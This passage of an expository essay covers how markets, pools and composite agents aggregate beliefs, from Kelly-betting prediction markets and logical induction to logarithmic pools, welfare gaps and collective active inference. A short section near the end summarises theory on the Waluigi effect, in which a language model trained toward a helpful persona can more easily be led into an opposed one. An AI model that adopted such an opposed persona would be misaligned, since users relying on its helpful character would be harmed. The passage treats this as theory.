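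Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth. Each had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds, in which the event happened 10 times, traders with beliefs near 2/3 held most of the money. The distribution of wealth over beliefs closely matched the probabilities that a single Bayesian would assign to those beliefs after starting with no idea how common the event was and seeing the same 15 outcomes. The researchers call this imaginary Bayesian the market's "composite agent".

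They also proved a limit on how much worse the market can do than any one trader. In each round, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability she gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. If L is the market's total score and Lᵢ is a trader's, a trader who began with a share wᵢ of the money ends with a share of wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). Since no share can exceed 1, the market's score can't exceed hers by more than ln(1/wᵢ). For Mara and Tom, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however long they trade and whatever the weather. If there had been frost on both of the first two nights, the market would have scored about 1.08 and Mara 0.45.

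With a million equally rich traders, the limit is about 14. This is still small over thousands of rounds, but in the early rounds the market may do much worse than its best member.

The market gives more weight to traders who forecast well, but its price can't move outside the range of its traders' beliefs. If frost came on 95 percent of nights, Mara would end up with nearly all the money and the price would settle near her estimate of 0.8.

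### Acting on the price

The partners could agree to pay for frost protection whenever the price is above 0.4, their break-even point. The price would then pass the guidance test, and it would be harder to manipulate than an average of announced probabilities, which Tom could lower to 0.4 at no cost. To lower the first night's price that far, he would have to sell Mara about 167 contracts, and he would lose his entire $100 if there were a frost.

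He might still think this worthwhile if he cared enough about the heaters. The derivation assumes that traders ignore how their own orders affect the price, which is reasonable in a large market but not in one with only two traders.

### Why anyone takes the other side

Mara has the same reason to hesitate as Alice had before betting on the cake, since Tom may know something she doesn't. A theorem of Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey implies that Bayesians who share a prior and a model of the world shouldn't trade in a prediction market. So, as with Aumann's theorem, people who keep betting against each other must differ in more than their information.

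*The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) traces such differences to people's models, meaning the facts they consider relevant. One person predicts a share price from the company's accounts and another from patterns in past prices, and each ignores most of what the other studies. Unless the differences are trivial, such people don't reach a common belief even after they learn one another's opinions. The belief of someone with the correct model often lies outside the range of their beliefs.

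Suppose frost comes exactly when the sky is clear and the air is dry, and that each condition holds on half of all nights, independently of the other. Mara looks only at the sky and Tom only at the humidity. On a clear, dry night, each gives frost a probability of 0.5 and thinks the other's evidence is irrelevant. Frost is certain, but every weighted average of their probabilities is 0.5.

Mailath and Samuelson also find that a crowd's average belief comes close to the correct one if its members together have enough information and their models lead them to interpret it in similar ways.

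Traders can treat the price as evidence without deferring to it completely. Many bettors stake only a fraction λ of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who does this bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose probability is λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of her own probability p and the price m. If Mara and Tom both halved their stakes, the first price would still be 0.50. After a frost, however, Mara would have only 65 percent of the money, and the price would rise to 0.59 instead of 0.68. The price would no longer update as the Bayesian forecaster's probability does. In a simulation with 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, recent outcomes affected the price too much, and it was still volatile after 150 rounds.

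### Traders with other attitudes to risk

Manski considers traders who maximize their expected wealth instead of its logarithm. Each has a fixed budget, which she spends entirely on frost contracts if her probability is above the price m, and entirely on contracts that pay if there is *no* frost if her probability is below it. The second kind of contract costs 1 − m. The market issues the two kinds in equal numbers. If a share s of the money goes to frost contracts, then

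s/m = (1 − s)/(1 − m), so s = m.

When budgets are unrelated to beliefs and there are many traders, this means a proportion m of the traders give frost a probability above m. At a price of 0.33, for instance, about two thirds give frost a probability below 0.33.

This sets bounds on the average belief. A proportion m of the traders have beliefs between m and 1, and the rest have beliefs between 0 and m. The average is lowest when beliefs in the first group are close to m and those in the second are close to 0, which gives m × m, or m². It is highest when beliefs in the first group are close to 1 and those in the second are close to m, which gives m + (1 − m)m, or 2m − m². A price of 0.9 therefore puts the average belief between 0.81 and 0.99, but a price of 0.5 puts it only between 0.25 and 0.75.

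The range is wide because such a price depends only on whether each trader's belief is above or below it. If the price is 0.5 and the traders who doubt frost lower their probability of it from 0.45 to almost 0, the price stays the same.

A market of these traders also learns poorly. If Mara and Tom bet this way with equal budgets, the first price is still 0.50, but a single frost bankrupts Tom. The price then jumps to Mara's 0.8, and Tom's opinion can't affect it again, whatever happens later.

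Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to an earlier draft of Manski's paper and showed that his risk-neutral traders are the most extreme case they consider. When they spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points and tried several common attitudes to risk, the price was typically within about one point of the average belief, though the gaps were larger for risk-neutral traders. On the eve of the 2004 United States presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's reelection cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62 percent of people thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted several distributions of beliefs to these two facts, and in each case the average belief was close to 0.55. This assumes that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, and prices near 0.5 tend to match average beliefs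 unusually well unless opinions are very widely spread.

Traders' attitudes to risk can determine which kind of pool the market computes. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the price is a weighted *geometric* average if all traders have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a trader's willingness to risk a given sum doesn't depend on her wealth. Each trader's order is then proportional to the difference between her log odds and the log odds implied by the price. Since the orders add up to zero, the market's log odds are a weighted average of the traders' log odds, as in a logarithmic pool. A trader's wealth doesn't affect her order, so winning gives her no extra influence. If Mara and Tom were traders of this kind, equally averse to risk, the price would be 0.50 on the first night and again after the frost, for as long as they could both pay.

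Some economists think Manski's result misses the point. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) questions whether anyone ever claimed that the price was the traders' average belief. It argues that the case for prediction markets is that prices predict well, and that Manski doesn't offer a better way to combine what people know. This is a fair defense of the price as a forecast, but a court still can't determine what a company's managers believed from the price in an internal market alone.

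### Guessing what others expect

The traders described so far keep their contracts until the outcome is known. In stock markets, people often plan to sell much earlier, so they care about what others will pay. John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice, so a sensible reader ignores her own taste and tries to guess what the average reader will expect the average choice to be.

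A rational person's estimate today must equal what she expects her estimate to be tomorrow. If Mara expects to raise her estimate tomorrow, she should raise it now. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that average expectations break this rule.

Suppose the value of an asset, θ, has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of many traders sees a private signal equal to θ plus an error, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The prior and the signal are equally precise, so a trader who sees the signal x expects a value of x/2, halfway between the prior mean and the signal. The errors cancel out across the traders, so the average signal is θ and the average expectation is θ/2.

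Now each trader predicts the average expectation. She knows that this average is θ/2, and she expects θ to be x/2, so she predicts x/4. These predictions average θ/4.

If θ is 1, the average expectation of θ is 0.5 today, and it will still be 0.5 tomorrow if nobody learns anything overnight. But today's average expectation of tomorrow's average is 0.25. A group that took its members' average expectations as its own would therefore wrongly expect its opinion to change, even though each trader correctly expects her own opinion to stay the same.

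The averages shrink toward the prior because traders share the prior but not their signals. A trader's signal is informative about θ, but the prior is a better guide to what other traders think. Each further round of guessing halves the result. If each day's price is the average expectation of the next day's price, then ten rounds before the asset pays out, the price is only about a thousandth of θ, even though the average trader expects the asset to be worth half of θ.

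Allen and colleagues then study a fuller model in which traders hold the asset for one period and learn from past prices. Prices in that model also depend too heavily on public information and respond to changes in value more slowly than the average opinion does.

Guesses about others' opinions can also push a price to an extreme. In the model of *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (2020), if everyone always believes the average person they trade with is slightly more optimistic than they are, the price equals the highest expectation that anyone in the market ever holds. This is true even if nearly everyone else expects less.

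### A market as one reasoner

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to describe how a single reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims. Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such claims. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But 10 percent would be a more sensible probability for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

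In their framework, every sentence of a formal language has a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner posts prices for these contracts each day, and the prices are her probabilities. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences. The traders are computer programs that see the prices and place orders. The time each program takes on day n must grow no faster than some power of n.

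The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such program can exploit her prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment, summarizes this as requiring that no efficient trader can reliably make money. More precisely, a program exploits her prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses don't. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A program that buys one contract a day risks a limited sum until the proof appears, and after that it makes 50 cents a day forever.

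Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm includes more trading programs as the days pass. It runs each program with various budgets and scales down any order that could exceed the budget. It then merges the programs into one large trader, giving less weight to programs further down the list and to versions with larger budgets. It searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the truth turns out to be, so the merged trader never gains more than $1 in total. This means no single program can make unlimited profits, because the losses of all the others are limited and the merged trader would then make unlimited profits too.

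The search for prices always succeeds because programs must change their orders smoothly as prices change. Without this rule, a program could trade abruptly on a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If it bought the contract below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above, it would trade at every price. With smooth orders, there is some price in between at which the program neither buys nor sells.

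The members of this composite needn't have expectations. Suppose a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50. A program can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1, even if it doesn't know what the sentence means. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this a major difference from ordinary methods of combining expert forecasts. Each program contributes a small correction, and the reasoner's probabilities emerge from all the corrections. They can't be an average of the members' probabilities, because many members don't have any.

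### What coherence in the limit guarantees

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges over time, and the limits form a coherent probability distribution. The prices of proven sentences approach 1, those of disproven sentences approach 0, and if two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" approaches the sum of their prices.

The inductor also learns patterns in theorems before it has their proofs. Suppose a fast program writes out a series of theorems, one per day, whose proofs take longer and longer to find. The inductor eventually gives each new theorem a probability close to 1 on the day it appears, however long its proof takes to find.

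Logical inductors also come to obey the law of iterated expectations, which average expectations violate. In the long run, the gap between an inductor's estimate of a quantity and what it expects its later estimate to be shrinks to zero. An inductor has one public list of prices, and if it predictably raised a price later, some program could profit by buying early. By contrast, the traders in Allen and colleagues' model have private signals, and nobody corrects the average of their opinions.

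These guarantees barely constrain prices on any particular day. The inductor could still fail the coherence test today by pricing both a sentence and its negation at 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computer program can compute, for every theorem, the day after which its price will stay above a threshold such as 0.99. With such a program, we could determine whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

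The prices of sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms will eventually cohere with all the others, but that doesn't make them right. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't choose actions or decide which questions deserve more thought. It passes the coherence test only in the limit and the guidance test only if something else acts on its prices.

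### Markets inside a mind

Some people have suggested that a mind made of many parts could run an internal prediction market. Its parts might bet on what the mind will observe in the next five seconds, or on which action would be best. The idea is attractive because no mind can gather all its parts' information in one place. A part that recognizes faces may be unable to pass all its evidence to a part that plans conversations, but it can place a bet, and the planner can read the price. Parts could also profit by finding inconsistencies in the mind's beliefs, as the trading programs do. According to some theories, subsystems in the human brain similarly bid for influence, and those with the best predictive records tend to win, though this isn't quite a prediction market.

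Such a market would work better for predicting observations than for choosing actions. Five seconds later, the mind knows what it observed and can pay the winners. But it never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen another action, and even if it did, its parts might disagree about which result was better. To settle bets about the best action, the mind would already need a standard of value that all its parts accept.

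## Agents treated as probability distributions that multiply together

The trading programs in a logical inductor place orders, while the reasoner they form assigns probabilities, so the whole is a different kind of thing from its parts. Some theorists want a composite to be the same kind of thing as its members, so that one theory could cover a person, her department and her company. A recent attempt treats every agent as a probability distribution and builds composites with the logarithmic pool.

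### The same kind of object at every level

Jan Kulveit points out in *Hierarchical Agency* that many agents consist of other agents, as corporations consist of departments and states of citizens. He is interested in cases where it helps to treat both levels as agents, and he uses Dennett's intentional stance to identify them. In his example, it is often useful to think of a corporation as having goals and beliefs about its market, whereas we can probably predict a random crowd better from individual behavior and the physics of crowds.

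Kulveit thinks we lack good mathematics for such cases. He wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object, which rules out one where workers are agents but together form something else, such as a "contract". He also wants the levels to be able to hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. Ideally, the theory could also express what it would mean for a composite to be kind to its members.

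Dietrich's linear-geometric composites meet the first requirement. They maximize expected utility, just as their members do, so they could join a larger composite in the same way. Wentworth's committees don't meet it, because each member can compare any two pizzas but the committee can't compare some pairs.

A composite agent need not be more powerful than its members. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has some agency of its own, but not much.

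### What the usual theories leave out

Coalitional agency is a research program with a similar aim. Its supporters think that sophisticated agents consist of parts that cooperate and compete, and which have parts of their own. They want a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. They think the two best candidates so far are both incomplete.

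Expected utility theory separates beliefs from goals, although people use the same concepts for both. When Mara learns to distinguish hard frosts from light ones, her predictions change, and what she wants may change too. The theory also explains little about agents that act on habits learned by trial and error, before they know why those habits work.

Its account of merging is also rigid. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities are each proportional to the amount of cake they get. A composite that maximizes a weighted sum of these utilities gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to how they divide the cake. Critics reply that people with such utilities would be happy to gamble for the whole cake, and that the weighted sum would favor sharing if extra cake mattered less to them the more they had.

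Supporters of coalitional agency concede this but say the approach fails when members can lie about their utilities or can't foresee every decision. In their example, a married couple could avoid all inconsistent decisions by letting one spouse decide everything while giving due weight to the other's wishes. The other spouse would have little reason to trust this arrangement, so each is likely to keep some power even if their decisions sometimes clash.

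The second candidate is active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs. When a prediction fails, the brain can either revise it or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction so rigid that changing the world is easier than changing the prediction. The theory attracts Kulveit because it makes beliefs and goals the same type of thing. Supporters of coalitional agency like this too, but they object that the theory doesn't yet describe how goals within one agent compete and bargain. It treats the parts of an agent as cooperating and only other agents as possible rivals, which makes one level special.

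They suggest that an agent's parts could make predictions through an internal market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on how good the results are. The market's prices would be the composite's beliefs, and the vote outcomes would be its goals. They also conjecture that expected-utility maximizers that bargained over how to make decisions would often settle on something similar. All of this is still tentative.

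### Predictions that are also goals

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a more precise theory of how such parts combine. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, each with probability above zero. Following active inference, they treat the distribution as both the agent's predictions and its preferences. The agent acts as if it draws an outcome at random from this distribution.

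Suppose Mara and Tom spend their free evenings together. If it were up to Mara alone, they would stay home on 80 percent of evenings, go dancing on 19.9 percent and go fishing on 0.1 percent. Tom's distribution is the same, but with dancing and fishing swapped. These probabilities represent both what each of them expects to do and how much each likes doing it.

Lee and colleagues obtain an agent's utility for an outcome by taking the logarithm of its probability:

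Uᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o).

With natural logarithms, Mara's utility is about −0.22 for staying home, −1.61 for dancing and −6.91 for fishing. The paper defines utility as the logarithm of probability because developers train language models to maximize the log probability of real text. To convert utilities back to probabilities, we raise e to the power of each utility and rescale the results to add up to 1.

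A composite's utility is the weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Converting that sum back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool. The composite is therefore another distribution and can join further composites in the same way. Dick and Jane had no compromise because their beliefs and values conflicted. That conflict can't arise here because a single distribution represents both an agent's beliefs and its values.

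### The welfare gap

Lee and colleagues also ask whether members benefit from joining. They define member i's *welfare gap* as

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ],

where P is the composite's distribution and the subscript on E shows which distribution supplies the outcomes. The first term is the member's average utility when the composite determines what happens. The second is her average utility when she does. If the gap is positive, she gains by joining.

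The table shows the two pools with equal weights.

| | Home | Dancing | Fishing | Mara's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara alone | 0.800 | 0.199 | 0.001 | −0.507 |
| Tom alone | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.199 | – |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.966 | 0.017 | 0.017 | −0.361 |
| Linear pool | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −1.031 |

With the logarithmic pool, Mara gains about 0.146, and Tom gains the same by symmetry. The pool gives dancing about 18 percentage points less than Mara's own distribution does. Nearly 17 of those points go to staying home, which she likes best, and fewer than 2 go to fishing, which she can't stand. Under the linear pool, they go fishing on a tenth of their evenings, so each loses about 0.524.

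We can rewrite the gap to see where gains come from. The entropy of a distribution, H(P) = −E_P[log P], measures how uncertain it is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Pᵢ) = E_P[log(P/Pᵢ)], measures how far P is from Pᵢ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The first term of the gap equals −H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ), and the second equals −H(Pᵢ), so

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

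For Mara, this is 0.5067 − 0.1722 − 0.1885 = 0.146. A member gains only if her uncertainty exceeds the composite's by more than the divergence between their distributions.

### When everyone can gain

If there are only two outcomes, the members can't both gain. Suppose that they can only stay home or go out, and that member i gives staying home a probability of xᵢ. If the pool gives it x, the gap simplifies to

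Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)).

A member therefore gains only if the pool moves further toward the outcome she already favors. When two members' probabilities differ, the pool always lies between them, so both members can gain only if the lower probability is above one half and the higher one is below one half, which is impossible.

If Mara would stay home on 80 percent of evenings and Tom on 20 percent, the pool gives 50 percent and each loses about 0.42. If Mara starts at 90 percent and Tom at 60 percent, the pool gives about 79 percent. Tom gains about 0.08, but Mara loses 0.25.

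With the linear pool, members with different distributions can't all gain, however many outcomes there are. We multiply each member's gap by her weight and add up the results:

w₁Δ₁ + … + wₙΔₙ = [w₁H(P₁) + … + wₙH(Pₙ) − H(P)] − [w₁KL(P‖P₁) + … + wₙKL(P‖Pₙ)].

A linear pool is more uncertain than its members are on average, because it adds uncertainty about which member's distribution applies. The first bracket is therefore negative, and subtracting the second, which is positive, keeps the total negative, so at least one member must lose. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to a random dictatorship, in which one member, chosen at random, decides alone. Mara loses whenever Tom is chosen and wants to go fishing.

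In the evenings example, three outcomes are enough for two people to gain from a logarithmic pool. Lee and colleagues prove that the same pattern works for any number of members. All members favor one shared outcome, and each gives a small probability to a private outcome of their own and far smaller probabilities to everyone else's. For any choice of positive weights, everyone gains if these probabilities are small enough.

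Some agents, however, can't form such a composite under any weights. Suppose three people each give a different outcome a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. Each person's utility is high for one outcome and equally low for the others, so each gains only if the composite gives their favorite a probability above 0.98. The composite can't do this for even two favorites at once. A composite that gives every outcome the same probability never benefits anyone.

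### Agents inside agents

In this theory, members can have members of their own. If we replace a member with several parts whose logarithmic pool equals the member's distribution, and divide the member's weight among them in proportion to their weights in that pool, the composite's distribution doesn't change. For example, pooling a company's departments would give the same distribution as pooling all the people in them, provided that each department's distribution was the pool of its people's distributions.

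We can always find such parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct members, all different from the whole. For two parts with equal weights, we can choose almost any distribution Q as the first part and then define the second by

P₂(o) = c × P(o)² / Q(o),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply the two parts and take the square root, Q cancels out and we get P back. We can also fix several parts in advance, as long as we may add at least two more to balance them.

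But a gain for the whole need not reach its parts. Consider splitting Mara into two parts with equal weights:

| | Home | Dancing | Fishing | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's restless part | 0.333 | 0.663 | 0.003 | −0.51 |
| Mara's homebody part | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.0002 | −0.10 |
| Mara as a whole | 0.800 | 0.199 | 0.001 | +0.15 |

Pooling the two parts gives Mara's distribution, so the couple's evenings stay the same. Mara as a whole gains from joining with Tom, but both of her parts lose. The restless part loses more because the couple hardly ever go dancing. The homebody part loses because they go fishing more often than it would, though still rarely.

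Lee and colleagues show that any composite in which every member gains can lose this property if we split a member the wrong way. If a member gains, so do identical copies of it and parts that are close enough to it. But if we split a composite itself into slight variations, we can't expect them all to gain, because their weighted gains and losses add up to zero to a first approximation.

This makes it harder to say that a composite benefits its members, because the answer depends on whether we count the members or their parts. A couple can be good for both partners and still be bad for every part of each partner.

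### Personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to language models. After developers train a model to be helpful, users can sometimes bring out the opposite character more easily, which people call the Waluigi effect after Luigi's villainous counterpart in the Mario games. Suppose a model is a pool of personas, and training gives more weight to a benevolent "Luigi" while keeping the model's overall distribution close to what it was. To offset the change, either a persona opposed to Luigi must gain weight or another persona similar to Luigi must lose some. If only one persona, "Waluigi", is opposed to Luigi, it must gain weight when the extra weight comes from personas that are neutral toward Luigi. Lee and colleagues instead state the condition as none of the other personas losing weight, which is impossible because the weights add up to 1. A second theorem states that,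 for a small, fixed amount of change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it makes bad outcomes less likely than strengthening Luigi alone does. Lee and colleagues present these results as a theoretical baseline and caution that "persona" is only a name for a component of the probability model, which need not match anything that people could identify inside a real system.

### What the members gain

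No member expects the composite to predict better than she does, so better prediction does not explain why members gain. If Mara scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, she expects her own distribution to outscore the pool by KL(P₁‖P), or about 0.336. Likewise, every member expects her own distribution to outscore any pool that differs from it.

The two comparisons give opposite results because they hold different things fixed. When Mara compares forecasts, she judges how likely each outcome is by her own distribution and asks which forecast will score better. In the welfare gap, her utilities stay fixed and the outcomes come from a different distribution. The gap measures how much she would like the composite to be in charge, so it concerns her goals rather than the accuracy of her beliefs.

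An outsider may still have reason to trust the pool. Whatever the outcome, a logarithmic pool's log score is at least as good as the weighted average of its members' scores. For Mara and Tom, it is better by about 0.19 in all three outcomes. But this compares the pool only with their average score, and each of them expects to do better than that average.

Mara's probability of 0.8 for frost is a forecast. If it were also her goal, she would prefer a frost to a mild night, although frost would destroy her fruit. Lee and colleagues' general definition avoids this by allowing a member's welfare to be separate from her probabilities. But then members can gain just because the composite is more optimistic than they are. Suppose Mara expects frost but wants a mild night, while Tom expects a mild night but wants frost because it would kill pests. Each gives the weather they want a probability of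 0.2, and the composite gives it 0.5. By the definition, both have gained, even though nothing about the weather has changed. Lee and colleagues' first existence proof uses similar examples, where each member is nearly certain of one outcome and hopes for another. Such gains are real only if the composite's distribution helps to determine what happens, as it does with evenings but not with frost.

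Even for evenings, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from cooperation. Mara would gain about 0.284 by always staying home, nearly twice what she gains from joining with Tom. She would also gain more than she does with Tom, about 0.20, by pooling with a more decided copy of herself that stays home on 98.5 percent of evenings. Lee and colleagues use this kind of copy in their proof that a parent's gain need not extend to its parts. A member's utility is highest for her most probable outcome, so she gains from any change that only moves probability to that outcome from the others.

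Under the rule that turns utilities into probabilities, Mara sometimes goes dancing even though she would be better off staying home. This makes sense if she also values variety, because her own distribution maximizes her average utility plus the distribution's entropy. But if we include that entropy in her welfare, joining a composite changes her welfare by −KL(P‖P₁), which is never positive, so no composite could be better for her than acting alone. The result that everyone can gain therefore depends on counting members' taste for variety when they act but not when we assess their welfare.

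This doesn't affect whether the pool counts as an expectation. The logarithmic pool gives one coherent distribution, while each member keeps her own. When all the members learn the same thing, the pooled distribution updates by conditioning. The pool passes the guidance test more easily than any other mechanism, but only because the theory assumes that an agent acts on its distribution.

### Which parts are real

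If every distribution can be split in countless ways, we need some reason to call certain parts the real ones. Someone who gives frost a probability of 0.8 could, for all we know, be an equally weighted pool of two parts that give it 0.5 and 0.94, or of two that give it 0.1 and 0.993. Since we can fix some parts in advance, we can find in her a part with almost any opinion, as long as we add others to cancel it out.

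We might count only the splits in which every part gains. That would rule out all splits of someone whose distribution covers only two outcomes, but it wouldn't usually leave just one split. If we changed Mara's distribution very slightly and adjusted Tom's to keep their combined distribution over evenings the same, both would still gain, so infinitely many such pairs could form the same couple.

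We don't have this difficulty with Mara and Tom, because we can ask each of them separately, watch what each does when the other is away, and change one's mind without changing the other's. For parts of a mind, we would need similar evidence, such as that a part keeps its outlook across many situations or that we can alter it without changing the others. The composite's distribution at a single moment doesn't contain this evidence.

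Another answer is that the choice of parts depends on what we want to explain. *A Phylogeny of Agents* imagines a fully automated firm made of many AI systems. We could describe the firm as a market for ideas and goods, as a system that predicts its inputs, or as a black box that maximizes utility. The essay treats these as different kinds of agent and warns that the firm could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. This fits Dennett's view that an agent is anything whose behavior we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent. The answer is less satisfying if we care about the welfare of the parts, since a part that exists only in one convenient description doesn't seem to be something we could treat kindly.

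### Whether minds are composites at all

Some critics doubt that single minds are composites of agents. They say that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that describing a mind this way is possible but not very useful. Kulveit defends the idea from experience, saying that some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he tries to get his different desires to trust the whole. Such experiences show that the description feels natural to some people, but not that their desires have the beliefs and plans that would make them agents.

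A second objection is that the decomposition has to stop somewhere. If every agent consists of smaller cooperating agents, the division never ends, and it becomes hard to say why a glass of water isn't a coalition of molecules. Some useful agents also have no obvious subagents. A simple chess program searches possible moves and rates the resulting positions with a fixed formula, so its beliefs and goals are separate, and neither belongs to a smaller agent inside it.

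Supporters of coalitional agency reply that the decomposition stops at agents with very simple jobs, such as picking up a cup within the next second. We could describe the cup agent by a utility of 1 for picking up the cup, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. In such a narrow task, planning hardly differs from following a habit. The mathematics of Lee and colleagues splits this agent's distribution as easily as any other, so the stopping point has to come instead from facts about how the agent works.

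A kidney looks less like an independent agent than its cells do, so a theory of agents that works for cells and for whole animals may not work for every level in between.

Critics further argue that when parts cooperate well enough, we no longer need to mention them to describe the whole. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms, each with a specialized job. Some sting prey, others digest it, and none can survive alone. The colony behaves so much like a single animal that we can predict what it does without knowing it is a colony. On this view, evolution and other forms of optimization tend to turn subagents into mechanical parts of a larger system that pursues its goals.

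Defenders accept that the two descriptions would agree for an agent that could plan perfectly. But they think an agent that plans imperfectly needs parts that understand the world in different terms. One part may propose a clever plan that another can't follow in detail, but the second should still be able to object that similar plans usually fail. If the agent forced both to use the same concepts, it would probably lose some of what one of them knew. This explains why a mind might keep several outlooks, but not why each must have its own goals, since a collection of forecasters with no desires could raise the same objection.

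## Group-level inference from simple parts

The golden shiner, a small fish, prefers dark water. A single shiner seems unable to tell in which direction the water gets darker, but a large school finds the dark. In most of the composites discussed so far, the members had expectations and the composite combined them. If a school of shiners expects darker water to its left, it does so without any member having an expectation about the direction. Researchers who work on active inference, the theory that treats goals as rigid predictions, have tried to work out what a group's own expectation would be in such cases.

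### A model and a boundary

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce what the agent observes. Mara's might give a probability for frost and, for each kind of night, a probability for each thermometer reading. Once she has read the thermometer, she can work backward to the weather by conditioning. Exact conditioning is often too hard to compute, so the theory has agents search a simpler family of distributions for the distribution q with the lowest *variational free energy*:

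F = KL(q‖exact answer) − log P(observation).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the agent minimizes F by choosing the q with the smallest divergence from the answer Bayes' rule would give.

The agent's preferences are a separate part of its model, held as fixed expectations about what it will observe, such as healthy fruit in Mara's case. She can therefore want a mild night and still think frost is likely, unlike an agent whose beliefs and goals are a single distribution.

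The agent also needs a boundary. A *Markov blanket* is a set of states that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the blanket's states, the inside gives us no further information about the outside. The blanket's sensory states carry influence inward, and its active states carry it outward. For the orchard partnership, the thermometer could be a sensory state and the heater switches could be active states.

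*As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) presents the free energy principle as the claim that any system with a stable boundary of this kind can be described as minimizing the free energy of its sensory states. Some supporters of the principle add that agents inside a shared boundary form a larger agent with its own generative model, so that cells make up organs, organs make up bodies and people make up societies. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) sets out conditions for this, including that members affect each other only through their own blankets. The parts of those blankets that face the outside world then form the group's blanket, and the parts that face other members become internal to the group. On this view, Mara and Tom's conversation over supper is part of the partnership's thinking.

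We can't learn what a group's model contains, or whether that model has any simple relation to the members' models, just by drawing a boundary around the group.

### Members that jointly sample from a group's model

*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins, Klein and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the group's model can be written down exactly. Each agent shows one of two states, up or down, and sees the states of its neighbors. It assumes that all the states it sees reflect one hidden fact, uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each version of that fact is, and picks its own state at random with those probabilities.

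Suppose Mara, Tom and Vera live along a road, and each has a sign that can read "frost" or "no frost". Tom sees both of the other signs, but Vera sees only Tom's. Everyone assumes that a sign is right 80 percent of the time and that, without any signs to go on, frost is as likely as not. Mara has seen ice on her pond, so she leaves her sign on "frost". Tom and Vera keep revising theirs, one at a time. When Tom sees two frost signs, his odds on frost are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, so he shows "frost" with probability 0.94. When the signs he sees disagree, he flips a coin. Vera shows "frost" with probability 0.8 if Tom's sign reads "frost" and 0.2 if it reads "no frost".

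In the long run, the probability of any arrangement of signs is proportional to 4 raised to the number of neighboring pairs that match.

| Tom's sign | Vera's sign | Matching pairs | Relative weight | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | Frost | 2 | 16 | 64% |
| Frost | No frost | 1 | 4 | 16% |
| No frost | No frost | 1 | 4 | 16% |
| No frost | Frost | 0 | 1 | 4% |

Vera's sign reads "frost" 68 percent of the time. Someone who had the group's model and knew only what Mara's sign shows would give exactly that probability to Vera's sign reading "frost". Neither Vera nor Tom ever gives frost a probability of 0.68, since Vera's is always 0.8 or 0.2 and Tom's is always 0.94 or 0.5.

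Physicists call such a system a spin glass, after models of magnets in which each atom points up or down and influences its neighbors. If each pair of agents can have its own level of trust, the system is a Boltzmann machine, which computer scientists have long used for inference. They fix some of the units to represent data and let the others settle into states that fit the data. Heins and colleagues proved that their agents collectively do the same by following rules that depend only on their neighbors.

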